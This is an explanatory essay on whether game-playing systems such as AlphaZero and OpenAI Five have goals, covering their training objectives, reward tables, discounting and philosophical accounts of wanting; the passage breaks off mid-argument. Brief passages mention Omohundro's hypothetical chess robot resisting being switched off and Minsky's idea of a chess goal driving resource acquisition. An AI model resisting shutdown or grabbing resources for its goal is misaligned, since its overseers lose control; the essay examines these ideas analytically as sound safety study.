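# Do game-playing AI systems want to win? Single-game objectives and goal-directedness

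## What a game-playing AI is trained to do, and what "wanting to win" could mean

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five are AI systems that learned to beat some of the strongest opponents of their day. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). OpenAI Five, built by OpenAI, plays Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Both learned mostly by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves while a training algorithm adjusted them based on how the games went. The training scored each game separately, so it didn't reward either system for playing one game in a way that would help it in another.

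People say that game-playing AI systems want to win, just as they say it of any strong opponent. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this is more than a figure of speech. They also disagree about whether pursuing a win in the current game means that a system has the kind of goal a person has, one that lasts after the game ends.

### One game of chess in the terms of reinforcement learning

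In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and changes so that it gets higher numbers. The program is called the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, matches the field's terms to those of chess. A board position is a *state*, a move is an *action*, and the score of the final position is the *reward*.

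A chess program playing White chooses one of twenty legal opening moves, Black replies, and the program chooses again from the new position. Under the usual scheme for chess, it gets a reward only when the game ends, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss. Even capturing Black's queen brings no reward. One game, from first move to result, is an *episode*. The next episode begins from the same starting position, whoever won the last one. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. Since every reward before the last is zero, a chess program's return is the result of the game.

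Many reinforcement learning tasks also use a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a win forty steps away counts for 0.99⁴⁰, or about two thirds of a win now, so training would favour quick wins over slow ones. Plaat sets the factor at 1 for chess and Go, which makes a win on move 120 worth as much as a win on move 20. Even then, later games carry no weight, because the sum of rewards ends with the episode, which here is a single game.

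The program's *policy* is the rule that turns a position into a choice of move, or into a probability for each possible move. Its *value function* estimates the return to expect from a given position. If a program in some position would win 70% of the time, draw 20% and lose 10%, the value of that position is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. (The number depends on who is playing. A position worth 0.6 to a master may be worth nothing to a beginner who can't find the follow-up.)

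For a small enough game, such as Plaat's example of noughts and crosses, a computer can work out these values exactly. It builds the tree of all possible continuations, marks the result at the end of each branch, and works back to the root, taking the highest value where its own side moves and the lowest where the opponent does. Chess has far too many positions for that, so a chess program has to estimate the values.

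Plaat points out that a policy or a value function can be a lookup table with one entry for every position, as long as the table fits in memory. When it doesn't fit, programmers use a neural network to estimate the answers. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. It has far fewer parameters than the game has positions, and it gives an answer even for positions that weren't in its training. If a table and a network give the same answers, they are the same policy from the outside.

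In *self-play*, the program plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. The training algorithm changes the network's parameters based on the results, so what happens in game 1,000 alters the network that plays game 1,001. But training optimises the result within a single game, and the score for game 1,000 doesn't depend on anything that happens in game 1,001.

### AlphaZero and OpenAI Five

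*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which started from random play with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. AlphaZero chooses its moves by *tree search* rather than simply playing the move the network rates highest. It simulates many continuations from the current position, favouring moves that look promising and that earlier simulations have rarely tried, and in match play it chooses the move that the simulations visited most. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, the champion conventional program, and in a match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost 6. DeepMind trained a separate instance for each of the three games, so the AlphaZero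 that plays chess has never learned Go.

OpenAI Five plays Dota 2 without tree search. In Dota 2 each player controls one hero, each team sees only part of the map, and the game ends when one side destroys the main building in the other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a typical game lasts 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with around 80 moves in chess. Their network of roughly 159 million parameters takes in what a hero's team has observed so far and returns a probability for each available action. The system draws an action from those probabilities, then repeats the process a fraction of a second later. Five copies of the same network run the five heroes. Hand-written rules handled a few matters, such as the order in which heroes buy equipment, and the training reward included points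 for things other than winning. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none.

### Three readings of "it wants to win"

In a textbook, Plaat writes that the agent's goal is to learn how to maximise the rewards it gets, and nearly everyone in the field talks the same way. This goal is part of how researchers set up the problem, not something they discovered by examining an agent.

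*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that researchers should recognise the *reward hypothesis* as an assumption. The hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Drawing on earlier mathematical work, the paper notes that a standard reward function can capture a set of preferences only if those preferences obey five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires every pair of outcomes to be comparable, but some pairs, such as happiness and justice, may not be.

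Chess fits that axiom well because it has only three results and the scoring ranks them. More relevant here is the same paper's complaint about how reinforcement learning treats agents. The field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but, Abel and colleagues argue, no standard model of an agent. The theory can therefore specify exactly what counts as winning at chess without specifying what happens inside the player. The designers rewarded winning during training, but whether the player wants to win is a further question, and people who ask it tend to mean one of three things.

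On the *predictive* reading, a system wants to win if assuming so helps an observer predict what it will do. An ordinary player facing AlphaZero can't reliably predict its next move, since anyone who could would play as well as AlphaZero does. But the player can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing and that it will probably win. This is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The predictive reading doesn't require the system to have any particular internal machinery. It only requires that assuming the system wants to win be more useful for prediction than alternatives such as tracing the program's code step by step.

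The *internal* reading also requires that something inside the system represent winning and that this representation select the moves. If an engineer altered the representation, the moves should change to match. AlphaZero has an obvious candidate, since its network estimates the result of the game and its search uses such estimates to compare moves. OpenAI Five is a harder case. Its network also produces a value estimate, but the system draws each action from the action probabilities, without a search to compare the values of different futures. If a representation of winning steers its play, it must be somewhere inside the network, and nobody can identify it from the design alone.

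On the *lasting* reading, wanting to win means pursuing winning at other times and in other settings too. A system with a lasting goal might accept a worse result today for better results next week, or act outside the game. Steve Omohundro's imagined chess robot has such a goal, and it resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off. This reading combines how long a goal lasts with how much the system can or will affect to achieve it, and these can vary separately. A program could care about the next hundred games but be unable to affect anything except chess pieces, or it could care about only one game but be willing to tamper with the clock.

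The human opponents of OpenAI Five show how people weigh a game against other uses of their time. When OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days, it won 7,215 of 7,257 games, and 3,140 of those wins came from games that people abandoned, sometimes before the main part of the game had started. A few players probably had connection trouble, but someone who quits a losing game typically gives up a small chance of winning to spend the next half hour on something else. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI Five does not abandon games. This does not show determination, because its training gave it no other use for the time.

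### One move

Interpretations of "wanting to win" differ over one move in the published record of AlphaZero's match with Stockfish. AlphaZero is playing White, and Black has just moved the queen to f8. White's options include pushing one pawn to c6 or another to d5. Silver and colleagues show the search at five moments, from a hundred simulations to a million, and give an estimate of White's prospects in each position on a scale from 0 to 100. The search considers c6, but AlphaZero eventually plays d5.

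An onlooker who assumes that AlphaZero wants to win can expect a move that improves White's chances, and a strong enough player might narrow the choice to a few candidates, perhaps including both pawn moves. That satisfies the predictive reading of "wanting to win". There is also a decent case for the internal reading, because estimates of this game's result helped direct the search that chose the move.

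Suppose that, in the same position, d5 would expose a weakness in Stockfish that its programmers would repair overnight, so that AlphaZero would do worse in every later game, while c6 is nearly as good and would not reveal the weakness. This scenario is invented and was not part of the match. A human professional in a long match would at least consider holding d5 back, because people save prepared ideas for the games that matter most. Later games cannot affect AlphaZero's choice, because the network's input describes the current position and every branch of the search tree stays inside the current game. Its estimates are the same as before, so it plays d5. AlphaZero therefore meets the predictive reading of "wanting to win" but not the lasting one, even though it makes no mistake by the standard its designers gave it.

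If we replaced AlphaZero with a lookup table that lists the move it would make in every possible position, the table would also play d5, and the onlooker's assumption would predict that move just as well. Nobody could build such a table for chess, though one for noughts and crosses is easy. The table would not estimate who is winning or compare moves. It would only have d5 stored as the entry for this position. It seems partly right to say that the wanting happened earlier, when AlphaZero worked out the entries, but that puts the goal in the process that made the table, and the question was about the system that plays.

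The facts about d5 are not in doubt, but people disagree about whether game engines have goals. Some hold that these engines are the best available demonstration that great competence doesn't need lasting goals. AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level and does nothing to influence the next game, which fits Eric Drexler's argument that developers can get very capable AI out of systems built for bounded tasks. Others hold that the engines already pursue goals in the full sense, but within a very small world. AlphaZero gives up pieces for advantages that pay off much later, and it keeps pressing towards a result despite its opponent's efforts to prevent it. On this view, the goal ends at checkmate but is still a goal. The two sides disagree partly about whether something has to last beyond a single game to count as a "goal". They also disagree about the factual question of whether what drives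 good play within a game is the same sort of thing that would drive behaviour beyond it, given longer episodes or a wider world.

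## What the objectives of AlphaZero and OpenAI Five contain

AlphaZero's one-line training objective includes winning only as something for the network to predict. OpenAI Five's objective is a list of 21 rewards and penalties, one of which is for winning. Both systems still play to win, and the published equations and reward weights show how the part of each objective that concerns winning affects which moves the system chooses.

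### AlphaZero's objective

In DeepMind's first account of the system, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as a function of the position s, with parameters θ:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of move probabilities, and v is an estimate of the result z, from +1 to −1, from the perspective of the player to move. For chess, p covers 4,672 moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal ones to zero. The input covers the last eight board positions, the player's colour, the move count, and a few facts the rules depend on, such as castling rights. It does not include the opponent's name, the match score or anything from an earlier game.

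In training, AlphaZero runs a search before every move, and the search produces its own list of move probabilities, π, from how often its simulations tried each move. After the game, the training algorithm has four things for each position: the network's p and v, the search's π, and the result z. It then adjusts θ to reduce this quantity, the *loss*:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. If the network predicted v = 0.3 and that side won, the error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The second term shrinks as p gets closer to π, so it trains the network to propose the moves the search selected. The third term penalises large parameters, which helps to stop the network from fitting its training games too closely, and c sets the strength of this penalty.

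A network that correctly predicts its own defeat (v = −1, z = −1) does just as well on the first term of the loss as one that correctly predicts a victory. Reducing the loss makes the network good at predicting results and imitating the search, but the pressure to win comes from the search itself.

### How predicted results choose a move

Each simulation in the search goes through the same cycle:

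1. It starts at the current position and picks a move, favouring moves that have led to high values in earlier simulations, that have a high probability in p, and that few simulations have tried.
2. It does the same from the next position, now for the other side, and continues until it reaches a position that isn't in the search tree yet.
3. The network evaluates that position, giving a new p and v. If the game has ended there, the program uses the true result under the rules instead of v.
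4. The program adds this value to the running average of every move along the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

Suppose there are three sensible moves, A, B and C, and the network's p gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. (The numbers are invented.) The first simulations mostly follow A, but the positions they reach have values around 0. The few that follow B reach positions worth around 0.4. B then has the higher average, so more simulations follow it, and unless they find a strong reply for the opponent, B ends with the most visits. DeepMind used 800 simulations per move in training. If 160 of them went to A, 600 to B and 40 to C, then π is 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, and AlphaZero will probably play B.

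The second term of the loss is about 1.12 for these numbers, and it would fall to about 0.69 if p matched π. So training shifts the network's probabilities towards B, and the next search from a similar position starts with a better proposal. Better play also gives the network more informative results to learn from. In each round, the search uses estimates of who will win to select moves, and the network learns to propose those moves.

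AlphaZero is trained to play for a win because of the scoring of finished games and the search rule in step 1, which favours high values, rather than because of the loss function. If the programmers had made the search favour low values, the same loss function would have trained a program that plays to get checkmated.

### Margin and speed

A win-loss objective leaves out much that human players care about. In Go, players count territory at the end, and White usually gets a bonus for moving second that includes a half point, so the game can't be drawn. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the expected result is v = 2P − 1, where P is the probability of winning. AlphaZero's search would therefore favour a move that wins by half a point 99% of the time (v = 0.98) over one that wins by twenty points 95% of the time (v = 0.90). A program trained to maximise its expected margin would almost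 certainly favour the second move.

A cautious human might also take the safe half point. But most people would collect extra points when these were free, whereas the objective gives the same value, v = 1, to every move that is certain to win. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) traces a known quirk of DeepMind's Go programs to this equal treatment of wins. The programs play needlessly poor moves late in games they are winning. Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, does the same.

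The same paper describes training a version of Leela Zero to predict the score difference instead of the winner, on a 9×9 board rather than the full 19×19. Carlo Metta, a co-author and strong amateur, played it fifteen times and won fourteen. The program had a clear advantage in several of those games. In balanced positions, though, it repeatedly played for a larger score when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result.

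That is roughly how one would expect a player seeking points to behave, and it suggests that the training target affects style in a way a human opponent can recognise. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because the program was also weaker than SAI, a comparable program trained on wins and losses, and a weaker player makes more mistakes of every kind. Its training also depended partly on winning. The search optimised for points, but a new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them.

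The speed of a win makes no difference to AlphaZero's objective, for the same reason that the margin makes none. Of the ten games against Stockfish that Silver and colleagues print, AlphaZero won one on move 52 and another on move 117. In training, both would have counted as +1. Delay matters only when it brings a draw closer, either under the chess rule about fifty moves without progress or because DeepMind counted training games that exceeded a set length as draws. Within those limits, the objective gives a mate in one and a mate in ten the same value.

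This is evidence against the systems wanting to win soon or by a lot, which people who want to win usually also want, but it is not evidence against their wanting to win.

AlphaZero's resignations in match play went against its objective. DeepMind's engineers added a rule, separate from the search, that made it resign when its estimated chance of winning dropped to 5%. In a game without draws, a 5% chance of winning has an expected result of −0.9, while resigning has a result of −1, so by the standard of its training AlphaZero should play on.

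### OpenAI Five's rewards

Berner and colleagues state that their goal was a policy with the best possible chance of beating professional players. In practice they maximised a hand-made reward with points for intermediate achievements, a technique known as *reward shaping*. The team drew up the list at the start of the project, from its own knowledge of Dota 2, and made only minor changes later. Some of its entries are:

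| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks (a building in the enemy base) | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | the hero concerned |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | the hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero concerned |
| Being in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 per second | the hero concerned |

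A barracks earns more than a win, and killing an enemy earns a penalty. Neither entry means what it seems to mean. A kill also brings a hero a lot of gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the penalty merely trims the total. As for the barracks, the training code multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time. A barracks that falls in minute 40 earns 6 × 0.6⁴, or about 0.8, while a win still earns 5. (Heroes become so powerful late in a game that, without this correction, the last stretch would have dominated what the network learned.)

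The code also subtracted the average reward of the enemy team from each hero's reward, so that harming the enemy pays as well as helping one's own side. Then it shared rewards within the team, by an amount that the paper calls *team spirit*, τ. If a hero earns ρ for itself and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero picks up 500 gold, worth 3 points, while its four teammates earn nothing. The team average is 0.6. With team spirit (τ) at 0.3, the setting early in training, the first hero gets 2.28 and each of the others gets 0.18. With τ = 1, the final setting, all five get 0.6. A lower team spirit gave each hero a clearer signal about its own mistakes while it was still learning to fight, although OpenAI ultimately wanted to optimize the reward at τ = 1.

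OpenAI changed the network's objective during training. At first the objective gave much more weight to a hero's own gold than to a teammate's, and by the end it weighted them equally. If a system's goal were simply its training objective, OpenAI Five's goal would have changed several times before it played the world champions, even though its designers wanted the same thing throughout.

### How far ahead a win counts

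AlphaZero's training target for an opening move is the undiscounted result of the whole game. OpenAI Five uses a discount factor, γ, of less than 1. Berner and colleagues describe the effect by a *horizon*

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the 0.133 seconds of game time between one decision and the next. A reward one horizon away keeps about 37% of its weight. Over the course of training, they raised H from 60 seconds to 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. At 7.5 decisions a second, a 45-minute game contains 20,250 of them, and the weight of a win at the end, as it counts for the first decision, is γ²⁰²⁵⁰.

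| Horizon | γ per decision | Weight of a reward 5 minutes away | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.99778 | 0.7% | practically nothing |
| 180 seconds | 0.99926 | 19% | 0.00003% |
| 360 seconds | 0.99963 | 43% | 0.06% |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 70% | 4% |

(A factor of 0.9997, which lies between the last two rows, would leave a win 45 minutes away with 0.2% of its weight.)

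Even at the longest horizon, a certain win at the end of a 45-minute game adds only about 0.2 to the return at the start, the same as each hero immediately gaining about 33 gold. OpenAI Five must therefore have learned to play the opening minutes mostly from nearer rewards, such as gold, experience and towers. The people who wrote the list of rewards included these because they knew that they lead towards a win.

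In a small experiment in the OpenAI Five paper, a network trained without the intermediate rewards still learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently, though it needed much more training. It fought in a coordinated way near the end of games but played less effectively at the beginning, when the reward for winning was far away.

When the team took a skilled agent with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training with longer horizons, its win rate rose, with diminishing returns at the longest settings of 6 to 12 minutes. However, the team later trained a second agent from scratch, called Rerun, whose horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun had a finished training set-up from the start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon. But it does show that an agent can win almost every game against a champion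 team when the final win has almost no weight in its first decisions.

How strongly winning steers OpenAI Five therefore changes during a game. In minute 44 a win is close and, because of the time weighting, worth far more than anything else on the list, while in minute 2 it has almost no influence. As with AlphaZero, the objective doesn't include later games, and none of the roughly 16,000 values that a hero's network receives describes an earlier game. The network has a memory for keeping track of what it has seen, but even if that memory held something from a previous game, training would reinforce the network only for what it did in the current one.

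### What does the optimising?

The training process, the search, and the trained network could each be optimising for these objectives. AI alignment researchers have argued at length about which of them do, using AlphaZero as a test case.

Some researchers hold that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to change a network, not something the trained network optimises. Training strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded action, which leaves the network with certain dispositions. These might amount to caring about winning, about capturing pieces, or about something stranger that went along with reward during training. On this view, the fact that reward shaped the network doesn't show that the network has reward as its goal.

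Critics reply that this may describe a network acting alone, but that AlphaZero also searches. With enough simulations, its search tree would grow into the complete tree of the game, with the true result at the end of every branch, and errors in the network's estimates would no longer affect its choice of move. On this view, the network only speeds up the search, and the system as a whole optimises only the result. Critics also point out that Go and chess programs of this type give up territory or pieces when ahead to make a win safer, and take big risks when behind, which a program that optimised for keeping pieces wouldn't do.

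The first side replies that AlphaZero's search mostly uses a learned estimate of game results rather than the actual results. They would accept that AlphaZero optimises reward if most of its strength came from searching over actual outcomes. Training an evaluator on a signal and then searching with that evaluator doesn't guarantee that the combined system pursues the signal.

A chess position offers around 35 legal moves, so there are about 1,225 ways for each side to play one move, more than the 800 simulations AlphaZero ran per move in training. In the match that Silver and colleagues reported in 2017, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million in the minute it had for each move. That would be enough to cover every line for two moves by each side, but not for three. AlphaZero searches selectively and follows promising lines much deeper than this, but in the opening and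 middlegame it still covers only a tiny part of the complete game tree, and almost every value it averages comes from the network. The guarantee about unlimited search is true, but it applies to a program that nobody can run.

Near the end of a game, more of AlphaZero's simulations reach checkmate or a draw. The program scores those outcomes by the rules, so a mistaken estimate from the network has less influence. AlphaZero therefore fits the first side's description best at move 10 and the critics' description best a few moves before mate.

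The Go program trained on score provides slight evidence about how much search can correct poor judgement. It ran 400 simulations per move in ten of its games against Metta and 20,000 in the other five. It won only once, in a game with 20,000 simulations. Pasqualini and colleagues weren't testing the effect of search, and one win in five games is too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, fifty times as much search didn't make up for the program's poor judgement, even on a board with less than a quarter of the usual points.

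Part of the disagreement is over what "reward" means. If it means the number that the training algorithm receives, AlphaZero doesn't pursue it in a match, because no training is happening and there is no such number. If it means the outcome that the number scored, AlphaZero's search does pursue it, using an estimate trained only on real outcomes. Whenever the search reaches the end of a game, the real outcome replaces the estimate. Pursuing the outcome is enough to satisfy the internal reading of "wants to win", even if AlphaZero is wrong about who is winning, just as a person who misjudges a position and plays a losing move can still have wanted to win.

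*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguishes between the developers, the system that does the training, and the agents it produces, each with its own implicit goals. The training system runs agents, records what happens and produces improved versions, but it doesn't collect rewards for itself. Drexler argues that rewards carry information that directs the training and aren't a source of value for the agents.

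OpenAI Five illustrates Drexler's point well. The penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy hero makes sense as a bookkeeping correction, and reading it as a dislike of killing would be absurd. Drexler adds that an agent in training doesn't learn from "its own" experience, because the training system pools experience from many copies. With OpenAI Five, it is hard even to say which agent played a given training game. Games ran at half speed, and the machines running them sent off data after every 34 seconds of play and fetched new parameters about once a minute, while the game was still in progress. A single 45-minute game therefore passed through dozens of slightly different networks, and the network that got the reward for winning had not chosen the opening moves.

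During a match, OpenAI Five's play is also less directly connected to its reward than AlphaZero's is. OpenAI Five doesn't receive the reward as an input or compute it, and it doesn't run a search that compares possible futures by reward.

The exception is the draft, in which the two teams take turns choosing their heroes before play starts. OpenAI trained an extra output of the network to predict the probability of winning. It computed this probability for all 4,900,896 possible match-ups of two teams from the 17 available heroes, and a separate program used these estimates to choose each hero, assuming the opponent would make the best replies. So for a few minutes before the game, OpenAI Five selected its actions by comparing estimated chances of winning, much as AlphaZero does. The prediction was not used to choose actions once the game began.

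Drexler's argument is less convincing for AlphaZero, because AlphaZero scores results during matches, as part of its search, as well as in training. Drexler allows for such cases in his report, noting that designers can collapse the levels. He also warns that a reinforcement learning system with a badly chosen objective and access to the internet could do great harm.

The report also cites a remark the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made around 1990, that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be a reason to turn all available resources into chess-playing machinery. Drexler's general answer is that such projects waste effort when a task is limited in scope and duration. A simpler answer for AlphaZero is that its search compares chess moves, and none of the 4,672 entries in p corresponds to acquiring a computer. The objective itself doesn't rule this out, since it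 would score a win obtained with stolen hardware as +1, like any other win.

The trained network is the remaining candidate. AlphaZero can play without search by choosing the move to which p gives the highest probability. No step that the programmers wrote then compares the results of different futures. The network reproduces the kind of choice that searches made during training, even in positions that no search examined. Its training equations are equally compatible with a vast set of memorised patterns and with a network that has learned to look ahead on its own. Researchers can only check whether it looks ahead by examining its insides.

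## Philosophical arguments on whether a game engine wants anything

In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) imagined a person playing chess against a computer and described three ways to predict its moves. He thought the player could sensibly talk about what the computer wants without examining its insides.

A player who takes the *physical stance* predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This is the right approach when the machine is unplugged. In principle it could also predict a chess move, but that would take an enormous amount of work. A player who takes the *design stance* uses knowledge of the program, assumes that each part does its job, and follows the instructions to their result. A player who takes the *intentional stance* ignores the program, works out the best move for someone with the goals of chess and the information the computer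 has, and expects the computer to make that move.

Even in 1971, Dennett thought, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent did best to treat the machine as a rational player. That means guessing at its goals, which Dennett took to be a weighted set including checkmate, winning pieces and defence. It also means guessing what it knows. If the human has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, it matters whether the computer has information about that. (AlphaZero never does, since its input leaves out the opponent.)

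Dennett thought doubts about whether a chess computer really has desires were misplaced. He defined an *intentional system* as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Calling the desires "goal-specifications" doesn't change the predictions. Anyone who dislikes ascribing beliefs and desires to a computer can refuse to do so and, as he put it, "accept its checkmates".

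Under Dennett's definition, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's way of predicting it. For example, a table could list a move for every position in noughts and crosses. An opponent with a copy can look up the next move and gains nothing by asking what the table wants, but an opponent without one may find the question useful. Whether the table counts as wanting something therefore depends on who is predicting it, although many people expect wanting to be a fact about the thing that wants. Dennett's claim allows for this because it was a modest one about prediction. He called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because the machine only played chess.

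Critics also make the more practical complaint that the stance only works for someone who already has a good idea of the system's goals. Everybody has one for a chess program, but OpenAI Five's goals are harder to identify. Someone who assumes that it wants to win will expect sensible play, but in the second minute of a game, when the final win had almost no weight in training, assuming that it wants gold and experience probably gives better predictions. Dennett's weighted set of goals can include both, but the observer would still need to find the weights. The obvious source is OpenAI's list of rewards, and using it means relying on knowledge of the design.

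### The queen that comes out early

Dennett later gave an example in which the desire or belief that people ascribe to a program appears nowhere in it. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early."

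Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked what could make such a remark true, and imagined several programs that would all earn it. One has a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, and while running it constructs the goal of bringing out the queen. Cummins set this case aside as boring, since the goal is in the system after all. Another considers its least valuable pieces first and moves the queen only if nothing else scores well enough. Its programmer wrote the scoring with the middle and end of the game in mind, so it rewards aggression, and since few early moves are aggressive, the program gets to the queen too soon. A further program fights for the centre with poor tactics, and good opponents exploit these until only the queen can protect its knights. (In that case, Cummins remarked, getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal.)

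The most useful example is a program with a direct instruction to move the queen out early in the game. The programmer presumably believed that this was good chess, but Cummins denied that the running program believes it. The program carries out the instruction without representing it, roughly as a rubber band carries out the rule of stretching when pulled. He argued that a belief requires at least a representation that exists while the system runs, can serve as a premise in its reasoning, and can be supported or undermined by evidence.

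AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning meets these conditions fairly well. It exists during the game, the search uses it to compare moves, and further simulations correct it. The preference for winning, however, lies in the search rule that favours moves with high average values. AlphaZero merely executes this rule, like the instruction about the queen, and doesn't represent the preference as it represents the likely result.

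It isn't clear that this counts against AlphaZero. Cummins's conditions are for belief, and a desire isn't supposed to be something that evidence confirms. A person who wants to win must also have some step that leads from judging a move better to playing it. That step can't be one more premise, or the reasoning would never end in a move. If AlphaZero has a desire, one would expect to find it in the search rule. OpenAI Five doesn't use a search rule during play, so it is closer to the queen case, where many different internal arrangements could fit the same description.

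### Wanting as steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use "want" for an outward pattern of behaviour and leave open what produces it. Soares, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. For Soares, a chess program that reliably steers the board to checkmate however its opponent moves already shows a certain kind of wanting. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals.

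MIRI's *The Problem* applies the idea to Stockfish. Nothing an opponent does will make Stockfish stop trying to win or go easy out of mercy, although it changes its plans immediately when the opponent gets in the way. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the word the same way: an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, whether or not it has anything like human feelings.

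Unlike Dennett's definition, this one doesn't depend on who is watching. A researcher could vary the starting position and the opponent's moves and count the results. The answer would be a matter of degree and would depend on the opponent. In its thousand games against Stockfish, AlphaZero lost 6 and drew 839, so it steered away from defeat far more reliably than towards victory. Like the predictive reading, though, the definition doesn't distinguish AlphaZero from a lookup table of its moves.

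*Chess bots do not have goals*, an online essay written against MIRI's account, grants that a chess program optimises winning, or something close to it, if one considers only legal chess moves. The essay argues that in the wider world, the program does nothing one would expect from someone trying to win. The program doesn't look for more games, protest when the opponent makes an illegal move, or bait weak opponents into mistakes. Many goals would produce the same moves on the board, but only a few of them would look like trying to win anywhere else, and the author sees no reason to expect training to produce one of those few.

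A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* replied in the discussion below the essay. The reply argued that chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs that people could check them all in advance, and that a program can be safe for this reason while still pursuing a goal. The essayist suspected that many people at MIRI think even a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation, but the staff member had never heard anyone there express that belief. Both expect a chess program to act only within the game, but they disagree about whether "goal" is the right word for what such a limited program pursues.

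The absence of the behaviours on the author's list also has more than one possible explanation. AlphaZero doesn't set traps for weak players because its search chooses the opponent's moves using the same estimates as its own, so in effect it assumes an opponent as good as itself. A person who believed that every opponent was a world champion wouldn't set such traps either, however much they wanted to win. Likewise, looking for more games requires both wanting them and knowing that they exist. AlphaZero has no information about other games, so its failure to look for them doesn't show what it would do if it had.

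*The Road to Wanting*, also from the book's online material, suggests a different test. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched wasps that drag a cricket to their burrow, go inside to inspect the burrow, then come out to fetch the cricket. If he moved the cricket during the inspection, a wasp would repeat the routine, in one case forty times. In another colony, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares find the second wasp more purposeful because she behaves as though she can learn that her policy failed.

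AlphaZero resembles the second wasp during a game, when it replans after each of its opponent's moves, but it resembles the first over a match because it doesn't train between games. An opponent who finds a winning line can try it again the next day against the same estimates.

### Productive and unproductive desires

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, hold that AlphaZero has a desire, but one that can't develop into anything broader. They argue against a scenario they attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a specialised AI system improves its own abilities and, as a by-product, becomes a general agent, able to act in many kinds of situation.

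They start from a model of action that goes back to David Hume, in which desires set an agent's goals and beliefs guide it towards them. More accurate beliefs help the agent to reach its goals, but don't give it new ones. By their definition, an agent desires an outcome if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that outcome about. Following Dennett, they ascribe beliefs and desires wherever this helps to predict behaviour, without requiring consciousness or a nervous system.

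They call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a diverse set of situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad, and with other beliefs it would produce other desires. They say that a thermostat, at the opposite extreme, desires only to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a certain reading, not to make the room comfortable.

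Jebari and Lundborg place AlphaZero near the thermostat's end of the scale. AlphaZero desires to organise the pieces on a chessboard into a winning position, and from this it can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3. It can't produce desires about anything except the board, so it lacks the more productive desire to win chess matches. If it had that desire, and adequate beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. Even a desire to make as many paper clips as possible is highly productive by comparison, because nearly anything in the world might help or hinder it.

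Their main argument concerns how an agent could get from the one sort of desire to the other:

1. The world can correct an agent's beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining can look out of the window. But no observation can confirm a desire for rain, so an agent left to itself can acquire new desires only from desires it already has.
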